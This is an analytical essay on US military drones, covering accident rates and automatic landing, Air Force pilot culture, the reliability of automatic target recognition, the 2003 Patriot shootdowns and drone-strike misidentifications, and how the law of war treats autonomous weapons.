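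The Gray Eagle rates come from figures in C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018), which reports one accident every 5,108 hours in 2016 and 12 accidents in about 77,400 hours in 2017. They are not directly comparable with the other rates, because the article's yearly totals must include accidents less serious than Class A mishaps. Those totals add up to more than 50, but the article counts only 35 Class A mishaps.

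Even so, automatic landing did not make the Gray Eagle a safe aircraft, because it could not help aircraft that never got back to the runway. At least 11 of the Gray Eagle's 35 Class A mishaps seem to have begun with engine trouble. Seven involved lost links, three aircraft flew into mountains, and two ran out of fuel while circling.

The Predator's mishap rate fell by about 65 per cent while pilots still landed it by hand. The Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* credits better pilot training and changes to the aircraft's design. Young's office had expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to cut the rate by 25 per cent. Some of the drop may reflect a change in how mishaps were counted, because in fiscal year 2010 the military doubled the damage threshold for a Class A mishap to $2 million. A destroyed Predator would still have counted,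 because it cost more than that.

The threshold matters more for the Army. A Shadow cost $325,000, so losing one did not reach even the old $1 million threshold for a Class A mishap, according to *Human Factors in U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents* (2006). Comparing the services by Class A mishaps alone would therefore make the Army's record look better than it was.

### How many crashes were the pilot's fault?

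If hand flying was the Predator's problem, people should have caused a larger share of Predator accidents than of Army drone accidents. Adams (2005) summarises an Air Force study of accidents in all four services. Robert Herz, a researcher at the Air Force Research Laboratory, examined Predator mishaps, and Fox News reports his result in *Human Error Behind Most Predator Crashes*. Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist working with the same laboratory, studied slightly later Predator mishaps, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports on his work in *Better Predator Operator Training Needed*. *A Review of US Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accidents* (Feltman, 2020) and the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* cover the Army's side.

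| Accidents | Share involving human error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All four services, 1994–2003 | 60% | Adams |
| Predator, 2003–2006 | 71% | Fox News |
| Predator, most recent when Nullmeyer spoke | 83% | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Predator, the 65 losses up to 2009 | 36% | *Young Slams AF Over UAV Dough* |
| Army drones, 2010–2015 | At most about 24% | Feltman |
| Shadow, the three years before fiscal 2019 | 17% | U.S. Army |
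| Shadow, fiscal 2019–2021 | 40% | U.S. Army |

The Army's human-error shares are mostly lower, as Young would have expected. But a share can also fall because something else got worse. If an aircraft has five accidents from human error and five from engine failure, the human share is 50 per cent. Ten more accidents from engine failure would lower it to 25 per cent, even though the operators had not improved. The Gray Eagle, which had engine trouble, may be an example.

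Investigators also count human error differently. The Air Force study in the table's top row counted every accident in which human factors were present, whether or not they were the main cause. Some accidents could reasonably be classified as either pilot error or a design problem, such as a Predator crash in Afghanistan on 2 November 2008. The pilot turned sharply to avoid a no-fly zone, and the aircraft spun out of control. The accident board blamed pilot error. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the board also listed a strong crosswind, the weight of a missile on the left wing, an autopilot that failed to limit the bank angle, and the Predator's tendency to be over-controlled.

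Weather and missions differed too. The Predator flew for most of a day and returned with little fuel left. Brigadier General Guy Walsh, whose wing landed Predators at Kandahar in Afghanistan, told GCN that flying one so low on fuel in a crosswind was "almost like trying to fly a paper airplane", and that he had no second runway nearby that pointed into the wind.

None of these studies compares the same aircraft flying the same missions with and without automatic landing. The records indicate that automatic landing would probably have saved some Predators, but that most of the losses had other causes.

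### The Air Force's defence

Air & Space Forces Magazine answered Young within days. The Pentagon had told the Air Force to get as many drones over Iraq and Afghanistan as it could, and the service was keeping 35 round-the-clock patrols in the air. The Army's version was still years from combat. No automatic landing system was available for the Predator, and the one used on Global Hawk was too heavy.

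Major Kathryn Nelson of Air Combat Command explained the weight argument in more detail in *Computer Co-pilots 'Smarter' UAVs Could Prevent Human Error During Landings* (2009). She said the Predator weighed 2,300 pounds and the Reaper 10,000. A Predator with automatic landing would have to carry less fuel or fewer sensors or weapons, and she did not think commanders would want that. The Air Force also expected that pilots would have to take over from the Reaper's planned system in any crosswind above 10 knots, so they would still have to handle many of the hardest landings.

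Tom Cassidy, who ran the Predator's manufacturer, disagreed. He said that the system was not too heavy and that the Air Force "just told us they weren't interested". Cassidy wanted to sell the system, but he had some evidence. General Atomics' *Sky Warrior UAS Completes First Successful Automatic Takeoffs and Landings* says that the company had already tested automatic landing on a Predator of its own. This does not refute Nelson, because a test aircraft does not have to carry missiles and a day's fuel. But it does suggest that the Predator could carry the equipment, and that the Air Force preferred not to make the trade-off this required.

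The Air Force instead bought a laser altimeter to help pilots judge their height above the runway, and worked on an indicator to show whether the nose was up. The most common human error in landing crashes was touching down nose wheel first. Major Matt Martin, who had commanded a landing unit in Iraq, said pilots had no engine noise, no peripheral vision and no feeling of the ground rushing up. With the altimeter, Nelson said, the pilot would still do the landing but "would be landing a smarter airplane".

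The Air Force had broader arguments for using trained pilots, but they do not explain why those pilots landed the aircraft by hand. A Predator shared the sky with helicopters, jets and artillery shells. Its mission could change several times in a night, and it carried missiles, so the Air Force wanted someone with an aviator's judgement to make the decisions. These arguments are reasonable for the long middle of a flight. But nobody is choosing a target on final approach, and live missiles under the wings are a reason to use whichever landing method crashes least. The Army also put enlisted soldiers in charge of an armed version of the same aircraft in the same wars.

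### Automatic landing reaches the Reaper

In 2009 the Air Force planned to have automatic landing on the Reaper by 2012. It made its first automatic landing with the newer Block 5 version on 7 August 2018 and its first automatic take-off two days later, according to General Atomics' *USAF Completes First Auto-Land Using MQ-9 BLOCK 5* (2018). By then it had retired the Predator.

The technology for automatic landing already existed while the Air Force was landing Reapers by hand. General Atomics' *Predator B Demonstrates Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability* describes a system for the Reaper (which the company sells as the Predator B) taken directly from the Gray Eagle's, after the Gray Eagle had made more than 10,000 automatic take-offs and landings. *Predator B UAS Equipped With Automatic Takeoff and Landing Software* (Ball, 2016) reports that US Customs and Border Protection, which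 watches the border with unarmed Predator Bs, put the system into service in 2016. The weight argument never applied to the Reaper, as Nelson herself had said. The clearest sign that technical difficulty was not the main cause of the delay is that a border agency was using the system about two years before the Air Force first landed a Block 5 Reaper with it.

Springer, an Air Force maintenance officer who had commanded a squadron at Creech, offers a quite convincing explanation based on money, so pilots did not necessarily block automatic landing out of pride. In *Army and Air Force Unmanned Air Reconnaissance* (2009), he compared the two services' systems and judged them equally effective overall. He credited the Air Force with inventing remote split operations, which he thought had more potential than the Army's arrangement. But he found that Air Force leaders resisted spending more on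 drones past a certain point because they thought other missions would suffer. That changed after Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the service's top civilian and its top general in June 2008. The press mainly attributed the dismissals to the Air Force's handling of nuclear weapons, with drones as a further grievance.

A service that sees drones as taking resources from its fighters and bombers will be slow to pay for improving them, whether or not anyone objects to automatic landing. Pilot culture still matters in this explanation, but through its influence on the budget.

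### Enlisted pilots

The Air Force's rule on who may fly its drones is a better test of culture than its landing method, because changing the rule needs no new equipment. The Air Force allowed only officers to fly drones until Congress, in the defence act for 2017, told it to ease a shortage of crews by training enlisted pilots, as the other services did.

The Air Force started by using enlisted pilots only on Global Hawk, and planned to have 100 of them by 2020. Kinney and Rayman complained in War Room that Global Hawk units already had more officer pilots than they needed, so the programme did little to ease the pilot shortage. Global Hawk is also unarmed, and computers fly it.

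The Air Force may have made that choice because it wanted an officer to be responsible whenever an aircraft could kill someone. Or it may have opened the only job that its pilots did not regard as proper flying. Global Hawk differs from the Reaper in both respects, so we cannot tell from the decision which reason mattered more.

### Byrnes and Kreuzer

In 2014 and 2015, two Air Force officers debated automation in the service's *Air & Space Power Journal*. Captain Michael Byrnes, who worked with drones, went well beyond automated landing in *Nightfall* (Byrnes 2014), arguing that software would beat human pilots at air-to-air combat, the job that fighter pilots prize most.

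Byrnes built the case around an imaginary unmanned fighter called FQ-X. Colonel John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, had described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster tends to win. Byrnes reasoned that if a machine is better at every step of the loop, it should win. A person needs 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal, and he argued that a computer could make a vast number of corrections in that time. He also cited a 2008 laboratory experiment at MIT in which small aircraft learned basic fighter manoeuvres without anyone teaching them the tactics.

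Byrnes thought the Air Force would resist this because its power structure rests on fighter pilots. Commanding a wing, a large unit, leads to a general's career, and fighter officers could compete to command 26 wings while drone officers had only one. In an earlier survey, a third of pilots said they would rather leave the service than fly drones.

Major Michael Kreuzer replied the next year in *Nightfall and the Cloud* (Kreuzer 2015). He accepted that a program could carry out textbook manoeuvres as a junior pilot does, but doubted that it could cope when an enemy did something its designers had not imagined. He pointed out that experts had been predicting human-level AI within a generation since the 1940s. In his view, the MIT software ran calculations for a particular scenario and was not a mind that could learn to fight a war.

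Events have supported Byrnes on this point. In 2023 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. That is still far from winning a real air battle, but Kreuzer's argument from the history of failed predictions now looks much weaker.

His other objections did not depend on the software. Drones were getting more expensive as they got better, and crews took more risks with them, which increased losses, particularly among the Army's small drones. His own cost figures are mixed. Global Hawk cost $40,600 per flight hour in 2010, more than the crewed U-2's $31,000, but by 2013 it had fallen to $18,900. He also argued that allies find a squadron of crewed fighters more reassuring than one of robots, and that a state needs an officer it can hold responsible for the use of force.

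Byrnes's second article, *Dark Horizon* (2015), is more useful for explaining why the Air Force automated so little of ordinary drone flying. Byrnes surveyed 114 drone pilots and sensor operators and interviewed several others. One of his cases is Captain Brandon Magnuson, who found his squadron using spreadsheets to work out how to circle a target. Magnuson wrote a program that did the calculation and showed the pilot when to turn, and the obvious next step was to let the software steer.

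His superiors reasonably asked who would maintain the program once he moved on, and he found a contractor to do it. Some also feared that if software made the decisions too simple, the job would no longer be "flying". According to Byrnes, that attitude helped to sink the project. Technical limits such as weight or crosswinds do not explain this resistance to automation. But Byrnes had worked on the software with Magnuson, and his survey had no comparison group of other pilots, so this is one side's account of a workplace dispute.

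Kreuzer and Byrnes disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Kreuzer also complained that drone pilots faced a "glass ceiling" and that the service undervalued their work. He did not object to automating routine flight, and Byrnes did not want to give machines every decision to kill. One of Byrnes's proposals would let FQ-X fire freely at enemy drones but require its operator's approval before it killed a person. Kreuzer thought machines would need the least supervision in the opening days of a major war, when the targets are enemy aircraft, and the most later, when the remaining targets are on the ground and hard to tell from everyone else.

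## How reliable was software at identifying targets?

Kreuzer's point about ground targets rests on a technical problem largely unrelated to pilots or their careers. An aircraft can fly perfectly and still attack the wrong target. The US military has used software to classify targets in combat since the 1991 Gulf War, so its reliability can be judged from its combat record, including official inquiries into its worst mistakes.

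### How automatic target recognition works

Engineers call the task automatic target recognition. A typical system works like this:

1. A camera, radar or laser scans an area.
2. Software picks out patches that differ from their surroundings, such as a warm spot on cool ground.
3. It compares each patch with the kinds of object it knows. LOCAAS used stored shapes. Newer systems use a neural network, a program that has adjusted itself to a large set of labelled pictures.
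4. It gives each possible label a score.
5. If the score for a target passes a set threshold, the software reports a target, or the weapon attacks.

Someone has to choose the threshold, which is how closely an object must match a tank before the software identifies it as one. A low threshold finds nearly every tank but also misidentifies many tractors, and raising it reduces those errors but causes the software to miss some tanks. Better sensors and software improve this trade-off, but no threshold eliminates it.

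A program's confidence score measures how closely an object resembles the training examples, which can be very different from the chance that the label is right. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program to the news site Defense One. The program had learned to recognise a missile from pictures taken at a slant, and did badly when it had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its scores implied 90 per cent.

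Clutter also causes errors. A tank parked against a barn may merge with it into one odd shape, and a scrapyard contains many pieces that look like parts of vehicles. The enemy can also deceive the software deliberately. Camouflage hides the features the software uses to identify targets, and decoys imitate them. An inflatable tank with a heater inside, for example, has roughly the right shape and temperature. Raising the threshold for identifying a target rejects more decoys but misses more camouflaged vehicles, so no setting works well against an enemy who uses both.

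The hardest targets to identify are those defined by what people are doing. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain. More training pictures only partly solve this problem, because a person has to label them first and often can't tell what the man is doing either.

### When targets are rare

Even very accurate software can be wrong about most of the things it flags. Suppose it monitors 10,000 vehicles in a province, 10 of which are hostile. If it catches 99 per cent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will flag about 10 hostile vehicles and about 100 that are not hostile.

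| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

The software flags about 110 vehicles, of which about 10, or 9 per cent, are hostile. A weapon that attacked everything it flagged would hit ten harmless vehicles for each hostile one. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were hostile, about 99 per cent of those flagged by the same software would be hostile. So a weapon good enough for a tank battle may be useless for the Predator's usual work, in which a few fighters live among many civilians.

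Now add a person who checks each flagged vehicle and is exactly as accurate as the software:

- hostile vehicles that pass both checks: 9.9 × 0.99 ≈ 9.8
- harmless vehicles that pass both checks: 99.9 × 0.01 ≈ 1.0
- share of these that are hostile: 9.8 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 91 per cent

This is a strong argument for human review even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the software, as long as their mistakes are independent. If the reviewer looks at the same blurred picture, or has already seen the software's answer, many of the hundred false alarms will pass the second check too.

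### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Army's Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, have two modes. In semi-automatic mode a human must approve every shot, while in automatic mode the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot had to work much lower, in crowded and ambiguous airspace. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began studying the Patriot in the late 1970s, says early work showed that its software was too "brittle" for automatic use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual cases badly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but reversed this instruction after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles.

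During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its radar display indicating that an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code, but got no answer. They had about 60 seconds to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

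The inquiry found that a whole series of safeguards had failed:

- Engineers had programmed the Patriot with very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, to cover the many types in use around the world. A descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq actually had.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
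- The aircraft could also have identified itself with a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of what else was in the sky.
- The Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

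US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and said the crew had followed existing procedures, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That seems fair. The crew reviewed the machine's classification, but almost everything they could check it against was missing or came from the same radar.

Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that people could check targets again before firing, but this precaution failed ten days later.

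On 2 April two Navy F/A-18 fighters were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook a fighter for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the others seem more credible. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

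Hawley instead says that the radar had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and that investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker near where the missile should have been and detected White's aircraft.

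If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. He had warned the Army in 1992 about automatic operation, so he had some stake in this reading. Still, it explains how trained operators could confuse a plane with a much faster missile, which had puzzled the Post's reporter. The accounts also differ on punishment. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Both could be true if the Army did not follow the recommendation.

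In a third incident, the crew of a US fighter attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. According to Fox News, the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which then bombed a radar.

### A real case of rare targets

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and considered it a substantial success against missiles. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and there were about 60 Patriot fire units on the ground. These figures allow a rough estimate of how rarely the system fired in error:

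- sightings, if every unit saw every sortie once: 41,000 × 60 ≈ 2.5 million
- friendly aircraft shot down: 2, or less than one per million sightings
- share of all engagements that destroyed a friendly aircraft: 2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18 per cent

The true number of sightings is unknown, and crews may have caught other false alarms before anyone fired. Even so, it is hard to imagine a complicated weapon with a much lower error rate, yet nearly one engagement in five still hit friendly forces. The board likewise wrote that "very-low-probability" failures could cause such incidents.

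The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It noted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol. Iraq had fired only a few missiles, so the Army had accepted the risks of automation for little benefit.

The Air Force acted faster and went further. After White's death, it barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for controllers to approve a shot in time, so the order largely took the Patriot out of the war, but Iraq fired no more missiles. The restriction was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

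The Army added oversight to its firing procedures and began training crews on cases like those of 2003, including how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought this was too little, because training was not much longer than before and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became really good at this one. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that its cockpit warning covered every kind of transponder failure.

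### Why testing could not settle the matter

More testing might not have revealed the Patriot's errors, because tests are poor at finding rare ones. If a system makes a mistake with probability p in each trial, its chance of completing n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below p, testers need about 3/p trials in a row without a mistake, or 3 million trials for an error rate of one in a million.

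LOCAAS's five successful flights fall far short of that. A weapon that failed 45 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The trials also have to resemble the war, which can differ from the test range in many ways. Even ten conditions, such as the angle of view, the weather and the amount of traffic, with five settings each, produce 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At one test a minute, trying each once would take more than 18 years. Simulation is far quicker, but a simulator contains only the situations its designers thought of. The Tornado was lost because of a faulty power supply, a missing set of codes and a shipment that had not arrived, and few designers would have put those three in the same scenario.

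An enemy will also behave in ways the software wasn't trained to recognise. In his later book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre recounts how DARPA engineers trained a robot for six days to detect approaching Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked along disguised as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them because it had learned what Marines look like when they walk normally. A human sentry would have noticed the pair laughing under the box.

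The third difficulty is that software changes. A new version may fix one error and introduce another, so test results from the old version may not apply to it. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) called for new testing methods because testers could not list every condition an autonomous system might meet, and the system might not respond to the same condition in the same way each time. The Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) judged the Pentagon's testing methods inadequate for software that learns and adapts. Both studies predate the use of modern image recognition on the battlefield. Neither treated the testing problem as a reason to stop pursuing autonomy, and the 2016 study urged the Pentagon to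 adopt it faster.

Recognition software has improved greatly since then, though the Pentagon publishes little about its accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images, managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Maven was already far faster than people, and current versions are probably much more accurate. But a tank is one of the easier things to recognise, and the snow result is another example of software performing worse in unfamiliar conditions.

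Independent evidence of how reliably software identifies targets may become scarcer. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, to cut its staff by about half. At the time, the military was buying more of the software that is hardest to test.

### People misidentify targets too

Software's unreliability would be a weak reason to keep human pilots in control if people were even worse at identifying targets. Critics of human control can point to two American strikes in Afghanistan in which people killed civilians despite having hours to look, good cameras and many colleagues to help.

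On 21 February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada tracked two SUVs and a pickup truck through Uruzgan province, near an American special forces team. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, which were carrying more than 30 civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) puts the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The Predator did not fire, but its crew had the job of identifying the people in the vehicles.

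The Army captain on the ground had to decide whether to attack, but he could not see the convoy. He relied on the Predator crew, who also passed on the findings of video analysts in Florida. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a condensed version of a Los Angeles Times reconstruction from military records, gives the sequence:

- **5.08 a.m.** Two drivers flash their headlights. Six minutes later the captain's team says that he intends to destroy the vehicles.
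- **5.15** The pilot thinks he can see a rifle. The camera operator says it may be only a warm spot.
- **5.37** The pilot reports that an analyst has seen at least one child. The camera operator doesn't believe it.
- **6.15** The travellers stop to pray, which the crew takes as a sign that they are Taliban.
- **7.40** The captain's team declares a positive identification, based on intercepted calls, the number of men and weapons that nobody has clearly seen.
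- **About 9.00** The helicopters fire, although the convoy has turned away and is now 12 miles from the team.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless. He also blamed two command posts for failing to analyse the crew's reports. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), McHale reported that the crew had led the captain to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents.

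The radio record shows how that could happen without anyone completely hiding the presence of children. The analyst's sighting became "two possible children", then adolescents or teenagers, and finally one teenager. The captain's team replied that a 12-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Article 36 (2022), a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, argues that those involved had already decided they wanted to strike and used the rules to justify it. This reading is harsh but has some support, because the captain's team had announced his intention to destroy the vehicles two and a half hours before it claimed to know who was in them. However, intercepted calls did suggest that the Taliban were gathering nearby.

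Several people reviewed the evidence before the Uruzgan strike, but there was hardly any independent review because they watched the same video and shared the same suspicion. The analysts had the best evidence against that suspicion, but they could reach the captain only through a crew that did not believe them.

The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bombing at the airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie presented the military's findings in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, the strike team received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some contradictory. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. At 8.52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the military linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch, and up to six Reapers were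 available to watch.

The team followed the car for eight hours. Its driver, an aid worker called Zemari Ahmadi, picked up colleagues, visited offices and loaded containers that the team took for explosives. At 4.53 p.m. a Reaper fired one Hellfire missile into the car while it was in a courtyard three kilometres from the airport. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The rare-target calculation applies to people here. The Corolla is one of the most common cars in Kabul, so nearly every white Corolla in the city was harmless. The stop at the compound was better evidence, and McKenzie said that militants fired rockets from there within a day. But many people may visit a building in a morning, and after that stop the team read ordinary errands as further proof. Eight hours of errands should not have changed anyone's mind, because they were as consistent with Ahmadi being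 a man at work as with his being a bomber.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, carried out a separate review and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the habit of noticing evidence that supports what one already believes. CBS News reports that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody saw the child at the time. Said found no crime and no individual negligence. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he calls what happened "an aggregate process breakdown". The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check that judgement. Among other things, he recommended giving someone in the strike team the job of arguing against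 the target, which would make at least one reviewer more independent.

Newer equipment has not solved the problem. In December 2024 the crew of the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea within about a minute. One hit, and the two aviators ejected. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Marine Corps Times (2025) reports that investigators found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed poor communication, rushed training and failed equipment. The incident resembled what happened in 2003, although this time investigators put more of the blame on people.

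Human decisions did not guarantee that targets were identified correctly, but software would not necessarily have done better. Nobody has published a count of how often drone crews watched harmless people and correctly held fire, so the crews' error rate is unknown and cannot be estimated from a few terrible cases. Software would also have struggled with the questions the crews got wrong. It might have counted the passengers in Uruzgan more accurately, but it could not have told from the video why they were travelling.

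Software could have helped crews notice children. A program that searched every frame for small figures would not have been affected by fatigue or by a theory about the car, and it might have detected the child in Kabul with two minutes to spare. It would raise many false alarms, but a mistaken detection of a child usually means only that the crew looks again, whereas a mistaken detection of a target may lead to somebody's death. The car in Kabul was parked, so the team could have waited.

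## Did the law require a human to decide?

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, required people to make certain judgements before an attack, but it did not require them to pick every target. It judges attackers by what they knew and how careful they were, so a mistaken strike is not automatically illegal. Aviation law, which governs how aircraft share the sky, required a pilot for most drone flights over the United States, whether or not the drone was armed.

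### One strike under the law of war

The *DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) is the Pentagon's legal guide for its forces. Its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions matter most for a drone strike. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for UN talks in Geneva, quotes all three from the Manual.

Suppose that a Reaper crew finds a truck with a rocket launcher on its back, parked beside a bakery.

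Distinction means that forces may attack military objectives, such as the launcher, but not civilians or civilian property, such as the bakery. The commander needs good grounds for believing that the truck is carrying a launcher and not drainpipes. The Pentagon expanded this part of the Manual in July 2023. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the new text describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

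Proportionality concerns the civilians nearby. If the commander expects the missile to destroy the launcher and kill three people in the bakery, the attack is lawful only if those deaths would not be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the commander expects. That advantage is large if the truck's crew is about to fire at a barracks, but small if the truck has stood there for a month without any rockets. The rule gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, so two honest commanders could reach different answers.

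Even a proportionate attack may be unlawful if the commander ignores a feasible precaution. The commander may be able to wait until the bakery closes at noon or the truck drives into open country, or use a smaller warhead. Waiting may not be feasible if the launcher is about to fire.

If nobody has found the truck, the commander might instead launch a weapon like LOCAAS to search a wide area for targets by itself. The commander knows nothing about the bakery and has to make all three judgements in advance for the whole area: what else might look like a launcher to the software, how many people live there, and whether anyone could call the weapon off. This is manageable over empty desert but very difficult over a town, because the weapon will not check how many people are in the bakery.

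The rarity of targets also matters legally. In the earlier example of vehicles in a province, even very accurate software flagged about ten harmless vehicles for each hostile one. A flag alone could hardly overcome the presumption of protection. A commander who knew the figures would struggle to justify a weapon that attacked everything it flagged.

### Duties fall on people

The US holds that these duties bind people, not weapons. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), an earlier paper for the Geneva talks, argues that a weapon does not have to work out whether its target is a military objective or whether an attack would be proportionate, but people must be able to use it in a way that respects those rules. Militaries have fired homing missiles for many years without expecting the missiles to make legal judgements. The 2019 paper adds the example of anti-tank mines, which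 a commander may lawfully lay in a mountain pass without intending to destroy any particular tank.

On this view, autonomous weapons are not illegal in themselves. Before the Pentagon buys a weapon, a lawyer reviews it, mainly to see whether the law prohibits its use in all circumstances. A weapon that searches for targets might pass because it would be lawful over a desert or the open sea, even if nobody could lawfully use it over a town. A general ban would also have been hard to reconcile with what navies already did. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers the close-in guns that most navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles.

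Under the same position, a commander cannot blame the machine, because the machine has no legal duty. A commander who launches a weapon expecting excessive civilian deaths breaks the law, even if the weapon picks the targets. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's weapons policy, also puts the duty on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon.

It is harder to judge when a person may rely on a machine's identification of a target. According to the 2019 paper, that depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other evidence there is, and how urgent the decision is. If false alarms are rare, intelligence reports support the identification and fighting is under way, it may be reasonable to fire. If false alarms are common, the surroundings contradict the identification and there is time, the operator should look for more information.

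The precautions rule gave the US a good legal reason to keep people checking the Reaper's targets. The 2017 paper accepts that it may be feasible to monitor a weapon and stop it if something changes. A Reaper already has a video link and a crew, so checking is usually feasible and skipping it would be hard to defend. The rule requires less for a missile that has flown out of radio range, because nobody can check on it. The rule can also support automation: according to the 2019 paper, using a reliable automatic seeker might itself count as a feasible precaution if it made a missile more accurate.

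The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, reads these rules more strictly. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) agrees that existing rules apply to autonomous weapons even though the law does not mention them. But the ICRC (2026) holds that those rules require people to make assessments specific to the context of an attack. The US accepts that people must judge an attack, so the practical disagreement is about how far in advance they can do so. A commander knows roughly what a weapon will find if it searches for only ten seconds after launch, but a school bus may arrive during a two-hour search.

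### Sparrow's argument

Military law has long held officers responsible for more than their own orders. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' war crimes and failed to prevent them or punish the perpetrators. An American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on this basis in 1945.

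The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to machines. A weapon cannot form criminal intent, so it cannot commit a crime that its commander should have prevented. A prosecutor would instead have to show that the commander was personally at fault in using it.

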